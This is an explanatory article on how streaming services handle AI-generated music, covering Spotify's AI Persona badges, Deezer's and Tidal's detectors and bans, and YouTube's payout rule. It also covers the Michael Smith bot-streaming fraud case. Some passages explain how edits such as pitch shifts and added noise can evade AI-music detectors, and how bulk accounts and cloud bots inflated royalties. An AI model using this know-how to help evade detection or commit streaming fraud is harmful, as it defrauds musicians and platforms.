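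Uploaders can also impersonate an artist without imitating them, by delivering a track under the artist's name so that it appears on their profile. Spotify promised faster reviews and said artists would be able to report such tracks before release. Futurism reports that one day later, a fake single called "Silkymoon Light" appeared under the name of Volcano Choir, a long-dormant side project of Bon Iver's Justin Vernon. Spotify has since introduced Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists approve releases before they reach their profiles. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that the company plans to offer it to all artists by the end of 2026. The feature will be less useful for musicians who have died, unless an estate or label watches the profile. According to Briefly's *Spotify's Attempt to Fight AI Slop Falls on Its Face*, uploaders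 have already put unrelated AI tracks on dead artists' pages.

The spam filter, announced at the same time, originally targeted uploaders' behavior. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* lists mass uploads, duplicates with altered metadata, manipulation of search results, and tracks that run just over 30 seconds. Spotify counts a play as a stream after 30 seconds, so an hour of 31-second tracks produces 116 streams, while an hour of five-minute songs produces 12. The filter tags the tracks and their uploaders, and Spotify stops recommending them.

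By October 2026 Spotify was using broader evidence. In a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), the company says it combines listener engagement and feedback, upload patterns, metadata, and the results of several outside AI detection tools. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that Spotify had also looked at the tracks listeners skipped or ignored, and said these were consistently slop or spam. Signs of AI can therefore now count against a track. Two songs with the same skip rate might be treated differently if a detector flags only one of them. Spotify's promise of equal treatment still describes its royalties, but probably not its recommendations.

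### Voluntary AI credits

Spotify also lets artists state in a song's credits how they used AI. These credits follow a standard from DDEX (Digital Data Exchange), which develops common formats for the information that labels and distributors send with a recording. The feature entered beta on April 16, 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026).

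The credits apply to roles, such as lyrics, vocals, instrumental performances or production. If a person and an AI model both contributed vocals, each gets a separate credit. Spotify shows the information in the song credits and the "Now Playing" view on mobile, but does not give the track as a whole an AI label. The company argues that AI use is a spectrum and that an "AI" or "not AI" label would be inaccurate for many songs.

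The credits are optional and only some distributors support them, so, as Radio Facts notes, a song without one may still contain AI. In August 2026 Spotify said it was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. The service adds just over 100,000 songs a day, but one song can carry several credits, so these figures are not enough to calculate what share of songs disclose AI use. Spotify has said the credits are not meant for down-ranking tracks, which removes one reason to hide AI use, though listeners might still react badly.

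### What the Velvet Sundown got past

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 as a four-man rock band, with a biography and group photos. Within weeks it had more than a million monthly listeners. In July its profile was changed to describe it as a synthetic music project made with the support of AI.

Spotify's rules at the time gave it little reason to act. The band had millions of streams, so the 1,000-stream threshold was no obstacle. It used its own name and released albums of ordinary songs instead of thousands of near-copies. The September 2025 measures probably wouldn't have caught the band either. An original AI voice does not break a rule against imitating real singers, and a voluntary credit is unlikely to expose people passing off an invented band as real. All these rules dealt with recordings or uploading tactics, and none required the musicians on the profile to exist.

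### Checking who the artist is

Spotify launched "Verified by Spotify", a badge for real artists, on April 30, 2026. To qualify, an artist normally needs at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three months in a row, 1,000 followers, a record of following the platform's rules, and signs of a real career such as concert dates or linked social accounts. Spotify excludes profiles that "primarily represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists" but accepts artists who use AI tools and present themselves authentically. It had verified 300,000 artists by October, according to Paul.

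Wieduwilt (2026), in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, argues that reviewers apply the AI exclusion inconsistently. Imogen Heap's authorized voice clone, ai.mogen, had no badge, but this is weak evidence because it had only 8,529 monthly listeners, below the normal minimum. A better example is that the virtual artist angelbaby, whose profile shows an animated rabbit, got the badge with about 488,000 monthly listeners, while the AI artist Olivia B. Moore had slightly more listeners and no badge. Spotify reviews artists on a rolling basis, so Moore may have been waiting for review, but the word "primarily" in the exclusion leaves reviewers a lot of discretion. Tiffany Naiman, who directs UCLA's music industry programs, told ArcaMax that Spotify was taking on an authenticating role that labels, tastemakers and curators used to have.

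The AI Persona badge has more serious consequences. Spotify announced it on August 11, 2026, and began showing it in mid-September. It marks an artist whose public identity is an AI-generated, photorealistic human, and Spotify assigns it in two ways:

- Artists can turn on a setting in Spotify for Artists, the company's dashboard for musicians, and get a badge that reads "AI Persona". They can't remove it later without contacting Spotify.
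- Spotify can review a profile's name and images and apply a badge that reads "Likely AI Persona". It notifies the artist, who can confirm the finding or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays.

Spotify is starting its reviews with artists above audience thresholds that it has not published. It says this will cover the vast majority of the profiles that users visit. It plans to let listeners report profiles. Spotify makes the final decision on appeals, and it may review a profile again if the artist changes the name, picture or biography.

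Spotify leaves music by artists with either version of the badge out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. A listener can override this for their own account by showing deliberate interest, for example by following an AI Persona. The music still appears in search.

Spotify hopes artists will disclose AI personas as readily as they have disclosed AI in their credits, but disclosing a persona immediately reduces a song's reach, which an AI credit is not supposed to do. A small act that doesn't disclose its persona may stay below the audience threshold and keep its recommendations. A larger act that expects a review gains little from waiting beyond a few more weeks of recommendations, so it may prefer to disclose and look honest.

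### A real singer and an invented one

Spotify says the badge "is about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made".

Ruth Calder, a hypothetical songwriter, performs under her own name and uses real photos. An AI model sings all her songs because she can't sing the high parts she writes. She shouldn't get an AI Persona badge, because her profile represents a real person. She could credit the vocals to AI but doesn't have to. Spotify can recommend her songs and verify her once she has enough listeners. If the AI voice copied a famous singer without permission, the impersonation rule would apply.

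Cole Maddox is a fictional country singer. A producer generated his face with AI and hired four session musicians and an anonymous vocalist to record the songs. There is no AI in the music, but Maddox's photos fit the definition of an AI Persona, so Spotify would leave his songs out of recommendations by default.

| Hypothetical case | AI Persona badge | Recommendations | Recording royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
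| Ruth, a real singer with AI vocals | No | Eligible | Normal |
| Cole, a photorealistic invention with human-played music | Yes, once he discloses or Spotify's review finds him | None by default | Normal |
| Cole redrawn as a cartoon | Probably not | Eligible | Normal |
| Ruth with 5,000 near-identical AI tracks | No | Likely to fail the spam filter | Normal for genuine streams above the threshold, unless Spotify removes the tracks |

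Cartoons are exempt because the rule applies only to "photorealistic" images. This protects acts like Gorillaz, whose animated members front a band of real musicians, but it also lets anyone easily avoid the rule by replacing an AI photo with an AI drawing.

Spotify says it judges identity because it can clearly determine whether a profile represents an actual human, which is much harder to do for degrees of AI use in a song. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, and judging identity directly addresses the deception in the Velvet Sundown case. But it does less for listeners who don't want AI songs. Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies* quotes one who counted six AI songs among the 30 in a week's Discover Weekly, a personalized playlist. The badge would not have kept those six out if real people had uploaded them under their own names.

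### What the 75 million figure counts

In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, a period it said was marked by the explosion of generative AI tools. It didn't say how many of the tracks were AI-made. Spam also includes duplicates and very short tracks, which people can produce without AI.

Some reports presented this figure as a count of AI music. The headline of MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* refers to "75 million AI tracks". TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) dates the removals to "2025 alone", although the 12-month period began in 2024.

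In a statement on October 20, 2026, Spotify again said that it had removed more than 75 million spammy tracks. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, says the removals took place in the last year. But Spotify gave the same figure in 2025, so it may be repeating the old count. If the count is new, Spotify removed a similar number of tracks two years in a row.

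According to the October statement, Spotify has also taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations and put AI Persona badges on thousands of profiles. Many of those tracks may still be on the service, because the figure counts removals from recommendations, not deletions.

Neither total is a good measure of how much money Spotify has protected. At 100,000 new songs a day, about 36.5 million arrive in a year, so either the 75 million tracks removed in 12 months must include many older ones, or the daily figure leaves out much of the spam. More importantly, a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. Deleting 75 million unplayed tracks wouldn't change any musician's pay, though deleting just 100 popular ones might change it noticeably.

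### When lost reach becomes lost pay

Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI music, as Houghton notes, so exclusion from recommendations isn't demonetization in the usual sense. For some tracks it has the same result. If a track gets n streams a year and a share s of them comes from recommendations, it keeps

n × (1 − s)

streams after exclusion, assuming that listeners don't go looking for it. Once this falls below 1,000, the recording earns nothing.

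Suppose recommendations account for 60% of a track's plays, a figure invented for illustration. Without them, a track with 240,000 streams a year would drop to 96,000, and at $0.003 a stream its income would fall from $720 to $288. A track with 2,400 streams would drop to 960, and its recording royalties would fall from $7.20 to zero. At this share, any track with fewer than 2,500 streams would lose all its recording income. The true share surely varies a lot between a new act and one whose fans search for it by name.

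The AI Persona badge will initially affect artists with larger audiences, who are more likely to suffer the partial loss, at least on their popular songs. Tens of millions of tracks on Spotify already had fewer than 1,000 streams, probably including many of the 50 million slop and spam tracks. The owners of those slop and spam tracks mainly lose the chance of a hit. That could still deter the second producer in the earlier example, whose whole profit came from ten songs out of a thousand.

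Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that an informational label now affects who gets an audience, and that the policy protects "a production class instead of listener taste". The first point is correct and matters most for a new act with no followers to override the default. The second is less accurate because the badge does not depend on how the music is produced. Ruth keeps her recommendations although she uses AI vocals, while Cole's human band does not prevent him from losing his.

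### The case for withholding royalties

Other critics think Spotify is too lenient. SlopTracker, a group that monitors AI uploaders, claims that 49 of them have taken roughly $2.5 million from real musicians, according to Tubefilter (2026). The estimate may be wrong, but royalties come from a shared pool, so money paid to AI uploaders leaves less for musicians unless the AI music itself brings in or keeps subscribers.

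If all $2.5 million came from Spotify, it would equal about 0.02% of the company's 2025 payouts. But that is about $51,000 per uploader, and a thousand uploaders earning that much would take $51 million, or nearly 0.5% of payouts. Spotify called that share material when it stopped paying for tracks with under 1,000 streams. Critics can fairly ask why Spotify cuts off human hobbyists to protect professional artists' royalties but still pays for fully AI-generated hits. Tidal already refuses to pay for entirely AI-generated music.

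Spotify does not appear to have answered SlopTracker directly. It generally argues that royalties should follow listening and that artists should decide which tools to use. It also says that AI use is a matter of degree. In the October statement that Stereogum quotes, it says that detection technology "has limitations, and it will only get harder as generative AI evolves." Spotify has no obvious financial reason to prefer AI music under these rules, since it pays out about the same share of revenue whoever receives it. However, a royalty ban would bring it more disputes.

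The argument that AI use is a matter of degree is strong against a ban on all AI-assisted music but weaker against a ban on songs made entirely by a model. Spotify also could not solve the problem by withholding royalties from badged artists, because that would deny royalties to Cole's session musicians while still paying a real person who uploads generated songs. The argument that detection is unreliable is less convincing because Spotify already uses the same tools to help decide what to recommend. A detection error in recommendations reduces a well-known musician's streams, but it can push a little-known musician's track below 1,000 streams and end its recording royalties.

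## Deezer, Tidal and YouTube Music: withholding royalties from AI-made songs

Spotify pays royalties on AI songs as it does on any others, partly because detection software has limits. Deezer, Tidal and YouTube rely on such software anyway, but they restrict AI songs in different ways. Deezer, a French streaming service, stops recommending fully AI-generated songs and refuses to pay for plays it judges fraudulent. Tidal, which belongs to the payments company Block, stopped paying royalties on these songs in the summer of 2026 and will start deleting them on December 9. YouTube is ending their share of subscription revenue, but they may still earn advertising revenue.

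### What Deezer withholds, and from whom

Deezer introduced its detection tool in 2025 and tags songs that the tool identifies as fully AI-generated. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published on Deezer's own site in October 2026, reported that the company had kept more than 42 million of these tracks out of recommendations. Deezer also leaves them out of playlists and charts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Listeners will also be able to filter them out of search results by the end of 2026. The filter will not cover AI-assisted songs, which Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says are harder to detect.

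Deezer's payment rule is narrower. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that Deezer excludes fraudulent streams, such as those generated by bots to collect money, from its royalty payments. Deezer does not appear to withhold royalties from an AI song that people choose to play, though the song's producer loses the listeners that recommendations would have brought.

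AI uploads to Deezer have risen quickly. In November 2025 the platform was receiving more than 50,000 AI tracks a day, or 34% of new music, according to TechRadar. By April 2026 it was receiving close to 75,000 a day, or 44%. Boles (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day for June in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*. In July, AI tracks passed half of daily uploads for the first time, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Deezer announced at the same time that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months.

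Deezer estimates that fully AI-generated music accounts for 1% to 3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to Boles. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI songs would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The true share could be higher because 85% is a maximum, and the two estimates may not cover the same period. If these figures are roughly right, removing the fraud returns most of the money that AI songs could take from Deezer's royalty pool to other rights holders. Refusing to pay for the genuine plays too would return less than half a percent of royalties.

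Listeners may not know when they are hearing AI music. Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 74% of those who use streaming services thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). If both percentages described the same group, at least 31% of it would be mistaken. But one song is enough to count, so someone with 280 songs in playlists, each with a 0.3% chance of being AI-made, would have a 57% chance of being included.

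In the same survey, 80% agreed that all AI music, including AI-assisted songs, should carry a label. Deezer can't easily label all of it because of how detectors work.

### How software recognizes a generated song

A music generator typically works on a compressed version of the sound and leaves the last step to a decoder, a neural network that expands the compressed version into a full waveform. The decoder has to make many samples out of few. A common method is to insert zeros between the existing samples and then smooth the result with a filter that the network has learned. If the decoder puts k − 1 zeros after each sample, the spectrum of the result is

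Y(f) = X(k × f),

where X is the spectrum before the step and f is frequency in cycles per sample. A digital signal's spectrum repeats at every whole number of cycles per sample, so Y contains k copies of X in the space where X had one. Any constant offset in the signal sits at frequency zero, and it reappears as a spike at every multiple of the new sampling rate divided by k. If a layer expands a signal fourfold to 44,100 samples per second, the rate of a CD, the spikes fall at 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. The filter weakens these spikes but can leave traces, which are usually too faint to hear.

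Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer analyzed this effect in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). They proved that the peaks come from the network's architecture and do not depend on its training data. They also tested output from the commercial generators Suno and Udio. A simple detector that looks for the peaks was more than 99% accurate in several of their tests.

In an earlier paper, *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024), the same group ran copies of real songs through an encoder and decoder, then trained a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. It was right 99.8% of the time. The researchers warned that a good test score is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a real service, where people edit their audio and use generators that the detector was not trained on.

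Edited audio is harder to identify as AI-made because the traces are small peaks at fixed frequencies. Slightly raising a song's pitch moves every peak. Added noise can hide the peaks, and formats such as MP3 discard some of the faint high-frequency detail where they occur. A fraudster can try several of these edits and keep one that evades detection.

A detector can miss music from generators it wasn't trained on, because a new architecture can put the peaks in different places. Tidal attributes 94% of the tracks it has tagged to Suno. If Suno redesigned its decoder, Tidal's detector might miss much of the incoming AI music until someone retrained it. The 94% may also be too high as an estimate of Suno's share of AI music, because a detector most easily finds music from the generators in its training data.

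Songs that combine human and AI-generated parts are even harder to classify. If a woman sings over an AI-generated backing track, the song contains the traces but is not fully AI-generated, and a detector based only on these traces cannot distinguish it from a song that is. Such a detector could also flag a human performance. The "fake" songs in the 2024 experiment were performances by human musicians that had only been passed through a decoder, and a musician who cleans up an old recording with a neural network could leave similar traces in it.

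Researchers have tried to rely less on faint traces in the audio by also analyzing the lyrics. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann et al., 2025) describes a detector that combines automatic transcripts of the lyrics with features of the sung voice. It was more robust to audio edits than detectors that use only audio. However, it has less evidence to use when a person wrote the lyrics, and none when the track is instrumental.

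### Tidal's first attempt

Tidal published its AI policy on June 29, 2026. It would accept AI music, but recordings it judged wholly AI-generated would carry a badge, earn no royalties, and be barred from its scheme for selling directly to fans. Music Business Worldwide dates the loss of royalties to June 29, but Tidal gave the date on its help page as July 15, the day the badges appeared.

Under the policy, Tidal would "not knowingly attribute royalties" to music it identified as wholly AI-generated, so a track the detector missed still earned money.

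The August version of Tidal's *AI Policy* limits the rule to wholly AI-generated recordings "due to limitations in AI-detection technology, and to avoid false positives". Tidal planned to extend it to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improved. The page includes a question about what happens to a track that is 99% AI-generated, and Tidal acknowledges that some partly generated music may stay unlabeled.

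The rule applies to recordings but not to compositions. Ruth Calder, the invented songwriter from the previous section, writes her own songs and has an AI model sing them. If she also plays the guitar, her recordings aren't wholly AI-generated. If the model supplies the guitar too, she loses her royalties on Tidal even though she wrote every word and note. A band that records a song written entirely by a chatbot keeps its royalties. This fits poorly with Tidal's stated priority of paying for works that people produced, wrote and performed.

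### The ban

On November 24, 2026, Tidal announced that it would ban wholly AI-generated music but still allow AI-assisted music. Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal at Block, said tagging and demonetizing AI music had not been enough (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). From December 9, Tidal will delete wholly AI-generated recordings, forbid distributors to deliver them, and reject any submission labeled in its metadata as made by AI tools alone. The ban also covers tracks that Tidal itself identifies as AI-generated (Breihan, 2026, *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music*).

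Tidal said that 43% of the tracks it received in the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and that the share passed 60% on November 6. However, AI tracks made up only 6.3% of the whole catalog.

The company gave two main reasons. AI tracks were making human artists harder to find, in searches and elsewhere, and some tracks impersonated artists. It had already removed more than 65,000 tracks for impersonation. Cutting off royalties does little about either problem. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that a fan who searches for a singer can still find someone else's recording under that singer's name, whether or not it earns anything.

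Tidal also said that deceptive AI music diverts royalties from artists. That was a good argument for the June policy but is a weaker one for the ban, because any track Tidal can identify and delete had already stopped earning royalties. Deletion could still help human artists a little if listeners play their songs instead of the deleted ones.

### 27 million, 29 million and 96%

Reports of Tidal's AI music ban differ on how many tracks it would delete. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) put the total at roughly 27 million, while most other outlets gave 29 million. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) explains that Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks by the time of the announcement, and that Andersen estimated deletions would reach 29 million by early 2027.

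Boles found no report that explained the gap, but new deliveries probably account for most of it. Andersen expects Tidal to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day once the ban begins. At that rate, 1.2 to 1.3 million tracks would arrive in the 15 days between the announcement and December 9. The rest of the gap could be rounding or older tracks that Tidal hasn't tagged yet.

According to Tidal, 96% of the tracks tagged as AI-generated had no streams in the past three months. Andersen wrote that 96% of AI-generated songs "receive zero plays at all", which sounds as if nobody ever played them, but some may have had listeners before those three months.

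Many of these tracks had also had little time to find an audience. At 80,000 to 85,000 new tracks a day, about 7.4 million, more than a quarter of the total, would have arrived within the last 90 days. This hardly changes the result, because even if none of the new tracks had been played, about 94% of the older ones would have gone unplayed too.

A bigger weakness is that Tidal gave no comparable figure for human music. Spotify has tens of millions of tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, and Tidal is a far smaller service, so a large share of its human recordings may well go three months without a play. The 96% figure shows that deleting AI tracks will affect subscribers very little, but without a comparison it can't show that listeners avoid AI music because it is AI-made.

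### What a small error rate does to a large catalog

Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French institute for music research. Houghton reports that the company claims 99% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 0.02%. A false positive here is a human or AI-assisted recording that the detector flags as fully AI-generated.

Let p be the share of AI tracks in a batch, t the chance that the detector flags an AI track, and f the chance that it flags any other track. The share of flagged tracks that are mistakes is

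(1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × t].

Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 0.02% of human-made ones. In a sample of a million tracks from Tidal's catalog, 6.3% of them AI-generated, it would catch 62,370 of the 63,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag about 187 of the other 937,000. About one flagged track in 330 would be a mistake. Among new deliveries, 43% of which are AI-generated, about one flagged track in 3,700 would be a mistake, because a smaller share of the tracks are human-made.

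A rate of 0.02% is low, but the catalog is very large. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of it, the total is about 430 million. Of the roughly 400 million other recordings, 0.02% is 80,000, which is more than Tidal has removed for suspected impersonation.

The mistakes also matter more than their share suggests, because only 4% of the tagged tracks, a little over a million, had any plays in three months. Real musicians usually have at least a few fans. If half of the 80,000 wrongly flagged recordings were among the played tracks, one in every 27 of those tracks would be a mistake.

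These estimates depend heavily on f, the rate at which human-made songs are wrongly flagged as AI-made. Ircam Amplify presumably measured its rate on a set of test songs, and the rate might be higher for musicians who use neural tools to clean or separate recordings. If f were 1%, about 13% of the flagged tracks in the catalog, or some 4 million recordings, would be mistakes.

Tidal had offered an appeal form since the summer, but Boles criticized the ban because no report described a way to appeal. The policy invites appeals from people whose track Tidal misidentified, on the condition that "you did not use AI to create the recording". A singer who used an AI backing track is allowed on Tidal under the new rule, yet doesn't clearly qualify to use the form. This gap is more serious under the ban, because a mistake removes the recording rather than costing the artist some royalties.

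### Why the uploads continued without pay

AI songs still made up 43% of deliveries to Tidal in the autumn, after it stopped paying for them in the summer, probably because hardly anyone uploads a song just for Tidal. A distributor sends one upload to many services, so a producer who wants to be on Spotify can also reach Tidal at little or no extra cost.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a song earns $6 across all services and costs 50 cents to make and upload. If Tidal provides 2% of the income, its refusal to pay lowers the producer's profit from $5.50 to $5.38. A small service acting alone can't change the producer's decision to make and upload the song. The producer would also gain nothing from the effort of deselecting Tidal.

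If this is right, services with different payment rules should receive similar quantities of AI music, and Deezer and Tidal do. Deezer, which still pays for genuine plays of AI tracks, was receiving nearly 90,000 of them a day in June. Tidal pays nothing for AI tracks and expects 80,000 to 85,000 a day. The two services use different detectors and the counts come from different months, so the match is only approximate.

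Comparing Tidal's deliveries before and after the royalty cut would give better evidence, but Tidal has published only the later figure. Deliveries could have fallen somewhat without anyone outside the company noticing. No one seems to have asked the uploaders about the cut, either.

Some producers may also have hoped to get past the detector, and others may not have heard about the rule. Many people probably make songs with Suno for fun and don't care about the money. Impersonation is unlikely to explain much, because the 65,000 tracks that Tidal removed for it equal only 0.24% of the tagged total. Unlike the single upload, these motives don't explain why the songs end up on Tidal in particular, though they help explain why people make them.

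The ban by itself therefore won't deter many producers either, since they earn nothing whether their tracks are deleted or demonetized. The rule for distributors may matter more, because a producer could lose access to several services at once if distributors check songs before delivery. But Tidal's metadata rule also gives distributors a reason not to label AI-made tracks, since a labeled track is certain to be rejected and an unlabeled one might get through. Boles notes that a steep fall in the AI share of deliveries after December 9 would suggest that distributors are filtering.

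### Bandcamp's wider rule

Tidal calls itself the first major streaming service to ban AI music. Bandcamp, a store where fans buy music from artists, had already banned it in January 2026. The Fader (2026) says Qobuz, a small high-fidelity service, also prohibits fully AI-generated music. But Music Business Worldwide describes Qobuz's policy as tagging AI tracks and removing those involved in impersonation or manipulated streams.

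Bandcamp's ban is broader than Tidal's. It covers music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), so it would probably exclude a song with a human singer and an AI-generated band. Bandcamp also forbids any use of AI to impersonate other artists "or styles". Read literally, this would stop a musician from using AI to imitate 1970s disco.

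Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious music for review, according to Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026). TechRadar doubted that Bandcamp could enforce the ban, given how much AI music Deezer was receiving. Human reviewers can consider evidence that a detector can't, such as project files or a history of concerts, but they can only examine music that somebody reports. Judging whether AI made a "substantial part" of a song is also much harder than judging whether AI made it "wholly".

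These weaknesses matter less at Bandcamp because buyers pay for a particular album, and an AI album that nobody notices takes nothing from a shared royalty pool. The ban mainly protects Bandcamp's reputation with people who go there to support musicians.

### YouTube's subscription payouts

YouTube announced its own rule on December 4, 2026. Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that the company was "currently rolling out changes to exclude tracks that are fully AI from subscription payouts". The rule affects subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium, a broader plan that also removes ads from videos.

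Fully AI-generated songs can still earn advertising revenue, but Diab told Axios that they can't draw from the shared pool that pays human artists (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). The distinction makes sense, since ad revenue on ordinary videos doesn't come from a shared pool.

A fully AI-generated song will earn nothing when subscribers play it, but it may earn ad money when other people do. If 30,000 of its 100,000 plays are by subscribers, only the other 70,000 could earn anything. A channel that posts hundreds of similar AI songs could lose its ad money under YouTube's rule on generic or repetitive content, and YouTube is also recommending less of the AI music it considers low-quality.

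The amount of money at stake is unclear. Diab told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was pulling market share and money away from human artists. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* that, in the same interview, Diab declined to say how much AI music YouTube has and said the financial impact on artists had not been significant so far. Both statements could be true if AI music's share is small but growing. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, presumably including advertising, and even 0.5% of that would be $40 million.

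YouTube may have both commercial and principled reasons for being more reluctant than Tidal to ban AI music. Diab argued that a platform for user-generated content should leave room for new things to grow. Google, which owns YouTube, makes a music generator called Lyria. Diab said musicians who use Lyria or a similar product to assist their creativity can still earn revenue and appear in recommendations.

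### What counts as "fully AI"

YouTube's announcement does not define "fully AI". Constantin, citing the Financial Times, says YouTube identifies such tracks using its own technology, producers' disclosures and digital watermarks, which are hidden signals that some generators add to their output. These methods don't settle how much human work a song needs before it no longer counts as fully AI-generated.

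The table applies three services' published wording to some invented songs. Tidal's column describes its rule from December 9.

| Song | Tidal | Bandcamp | YouTube subscription money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types one prompt and a model does the rest | Deleted | Banned | None |
| A person writes the words and tune, and a model generates the whole recording | Deleted | Probably banned | Unclear |
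| A person sings over an AI-generated band | Allowed | Probably banned | Probably paid |
| A chatbot writes the song and people perform it | Allowed | Unclear | Probably paid |

The second row is likely to cause the most disputes. YouTube says that musicians who use AI to help write or produce songs remain eligible. A songwriter whose only instrument is an AI generator could reasonably claim to qualify, but YouTube's detector would identify the recording as made entirely by a model.

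As with repetitive videos, a vague test is harder to game. Tidal's rule covers only "wholly" AI-made songs, which gives producers a reason to hum over the chorus, although a detector might flag the track anyway. But songwriters who depend on subscription money can't tell from the announcement whether their songs qualify for royalties or how to contest a decision.

The methods also work best against producers who don't hide their AI use. YouTube can easily identify AI-made songs when the producer discloses AI use or uses a generator that adds watermarks. If a producer discloses nothing and picks a generator without watermarks, YouTube has to rely on its detector alone.

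### Detecting a borrowed voice

In the same announcement, YouTube introduced a tool that looks for AI imitations of artists' singing voices. It extends an existing tool for faces. Once an artist or their representative opts in, the tool scans YouTube for imitations. When it finds a match, the artist can request removal or leave the content up.

This is in one respect harder than detecting fully AI-generated songs, because the software has to judge both that a voice is synthetic and that it resembles a particular singer. It should flag neither a human impressionist nor an invented AI voice. An unknown singer who naturally sounds like a star and uses AI to polish her vocals could be a false match. YouTube says that the artist may request removal, which suggests that the company will decide whether to grant it, but the star's manager has little reason to give the unknown singer the benefit of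 the doubt.

YouTube modeled the tool on Content ID, its system for finding copies of recordings. Content ID became popular with record companies partly because they can leave a copy online and collect the money it earns. Artists can't yet do this with imitations of their voices. Diab told Axios that control had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities". If YouTube adds payment, some artists will probably prefer to leave good imitations up, and the tool will become a way to license AI music as well as remove it.

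### The labels' part

Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to stop paying subscription money for fully AI-generated songs, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes. The major labels had a large stake in the subscription pool, and they had leverage because a music subscription is hard to sell without their catalogs.

YouTube's announcement opens with praise from Michael Nash, the chief digital officer of Universal Music Group, who calls the payout change "a very meaningful step". It also quotes the head of Create Music Group. YouTube says that artists and songwriters asked for fair pay too. It also admits that the financial impact was not yet significant, which makes the music industry's lobbying look more important. With artists' losses still small, YouTube might otherwise have waited.

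A label that licenses its catalog to an AI company could one day want the resulting songs to earn royalties. When Tidal introduced its first policy, it acknowledged a debate about whether songs from "fairly and properly licensed" models should receive them. So far, the rules at Tidal and YouTube make no exception for licensed models. Tidal will delete a wholly AI-generated song even if every musician in the model's training data consented.

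The same label executives also urged Spotify to exclude fully AI-generated songs from its payouts, but Spotify still pays for them.

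## Streaming fraud and the distributors who deliver the music

A streaming service that stops paying for AI-made songs can still lose money to artificial streaming, the use of bots or paid accounts to play songs and collect royalties. The songs can be made by people or by AI. AI matters mainly because it supplies songs in bulk, and the US prosecution of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, shows why a fraudster would want hundreds of thousands of them.

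### A thousand accounts that never stopped listening

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith in September 2024. Their indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes a scheme that ran from about 2017 to 2024 on platforms such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, registered accounts under fictitious names, and had as many as 10,000 active at once. He usually chose family plans, the cheapest way to buy several subscriptions, and paid with debit cards in the names of invented employees. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously.

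In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of the income. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts on each, and a bot could play about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day.

At half a cent a stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year. Each bot would have started a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, and brought in about $95 a month.

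The estimate of half a cent per stream was too high. In February 2024 Smith boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which works out to 0.3 cents per stream. At that rate a bot would earn about $57 a month, still several times the price of its subscription, and Smith profited from the difference. This was possible because a service that divides one pool by total streams lets an account that plays music all day direct far more money to its chosen artists than it pays in. Under the user-centric alternative, each bot could direct only its own subscription fee, minus the service's cut, so Smith would have lost money on every account. Someone who hijacked real subscribers' accounts could still profit under that system.

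### Why the scheme needed so many songs

Smith's own catalog had too few songs to spread that many plays across. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a coconspirator in May 2019. He had already tried using a music publicist's catalog and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

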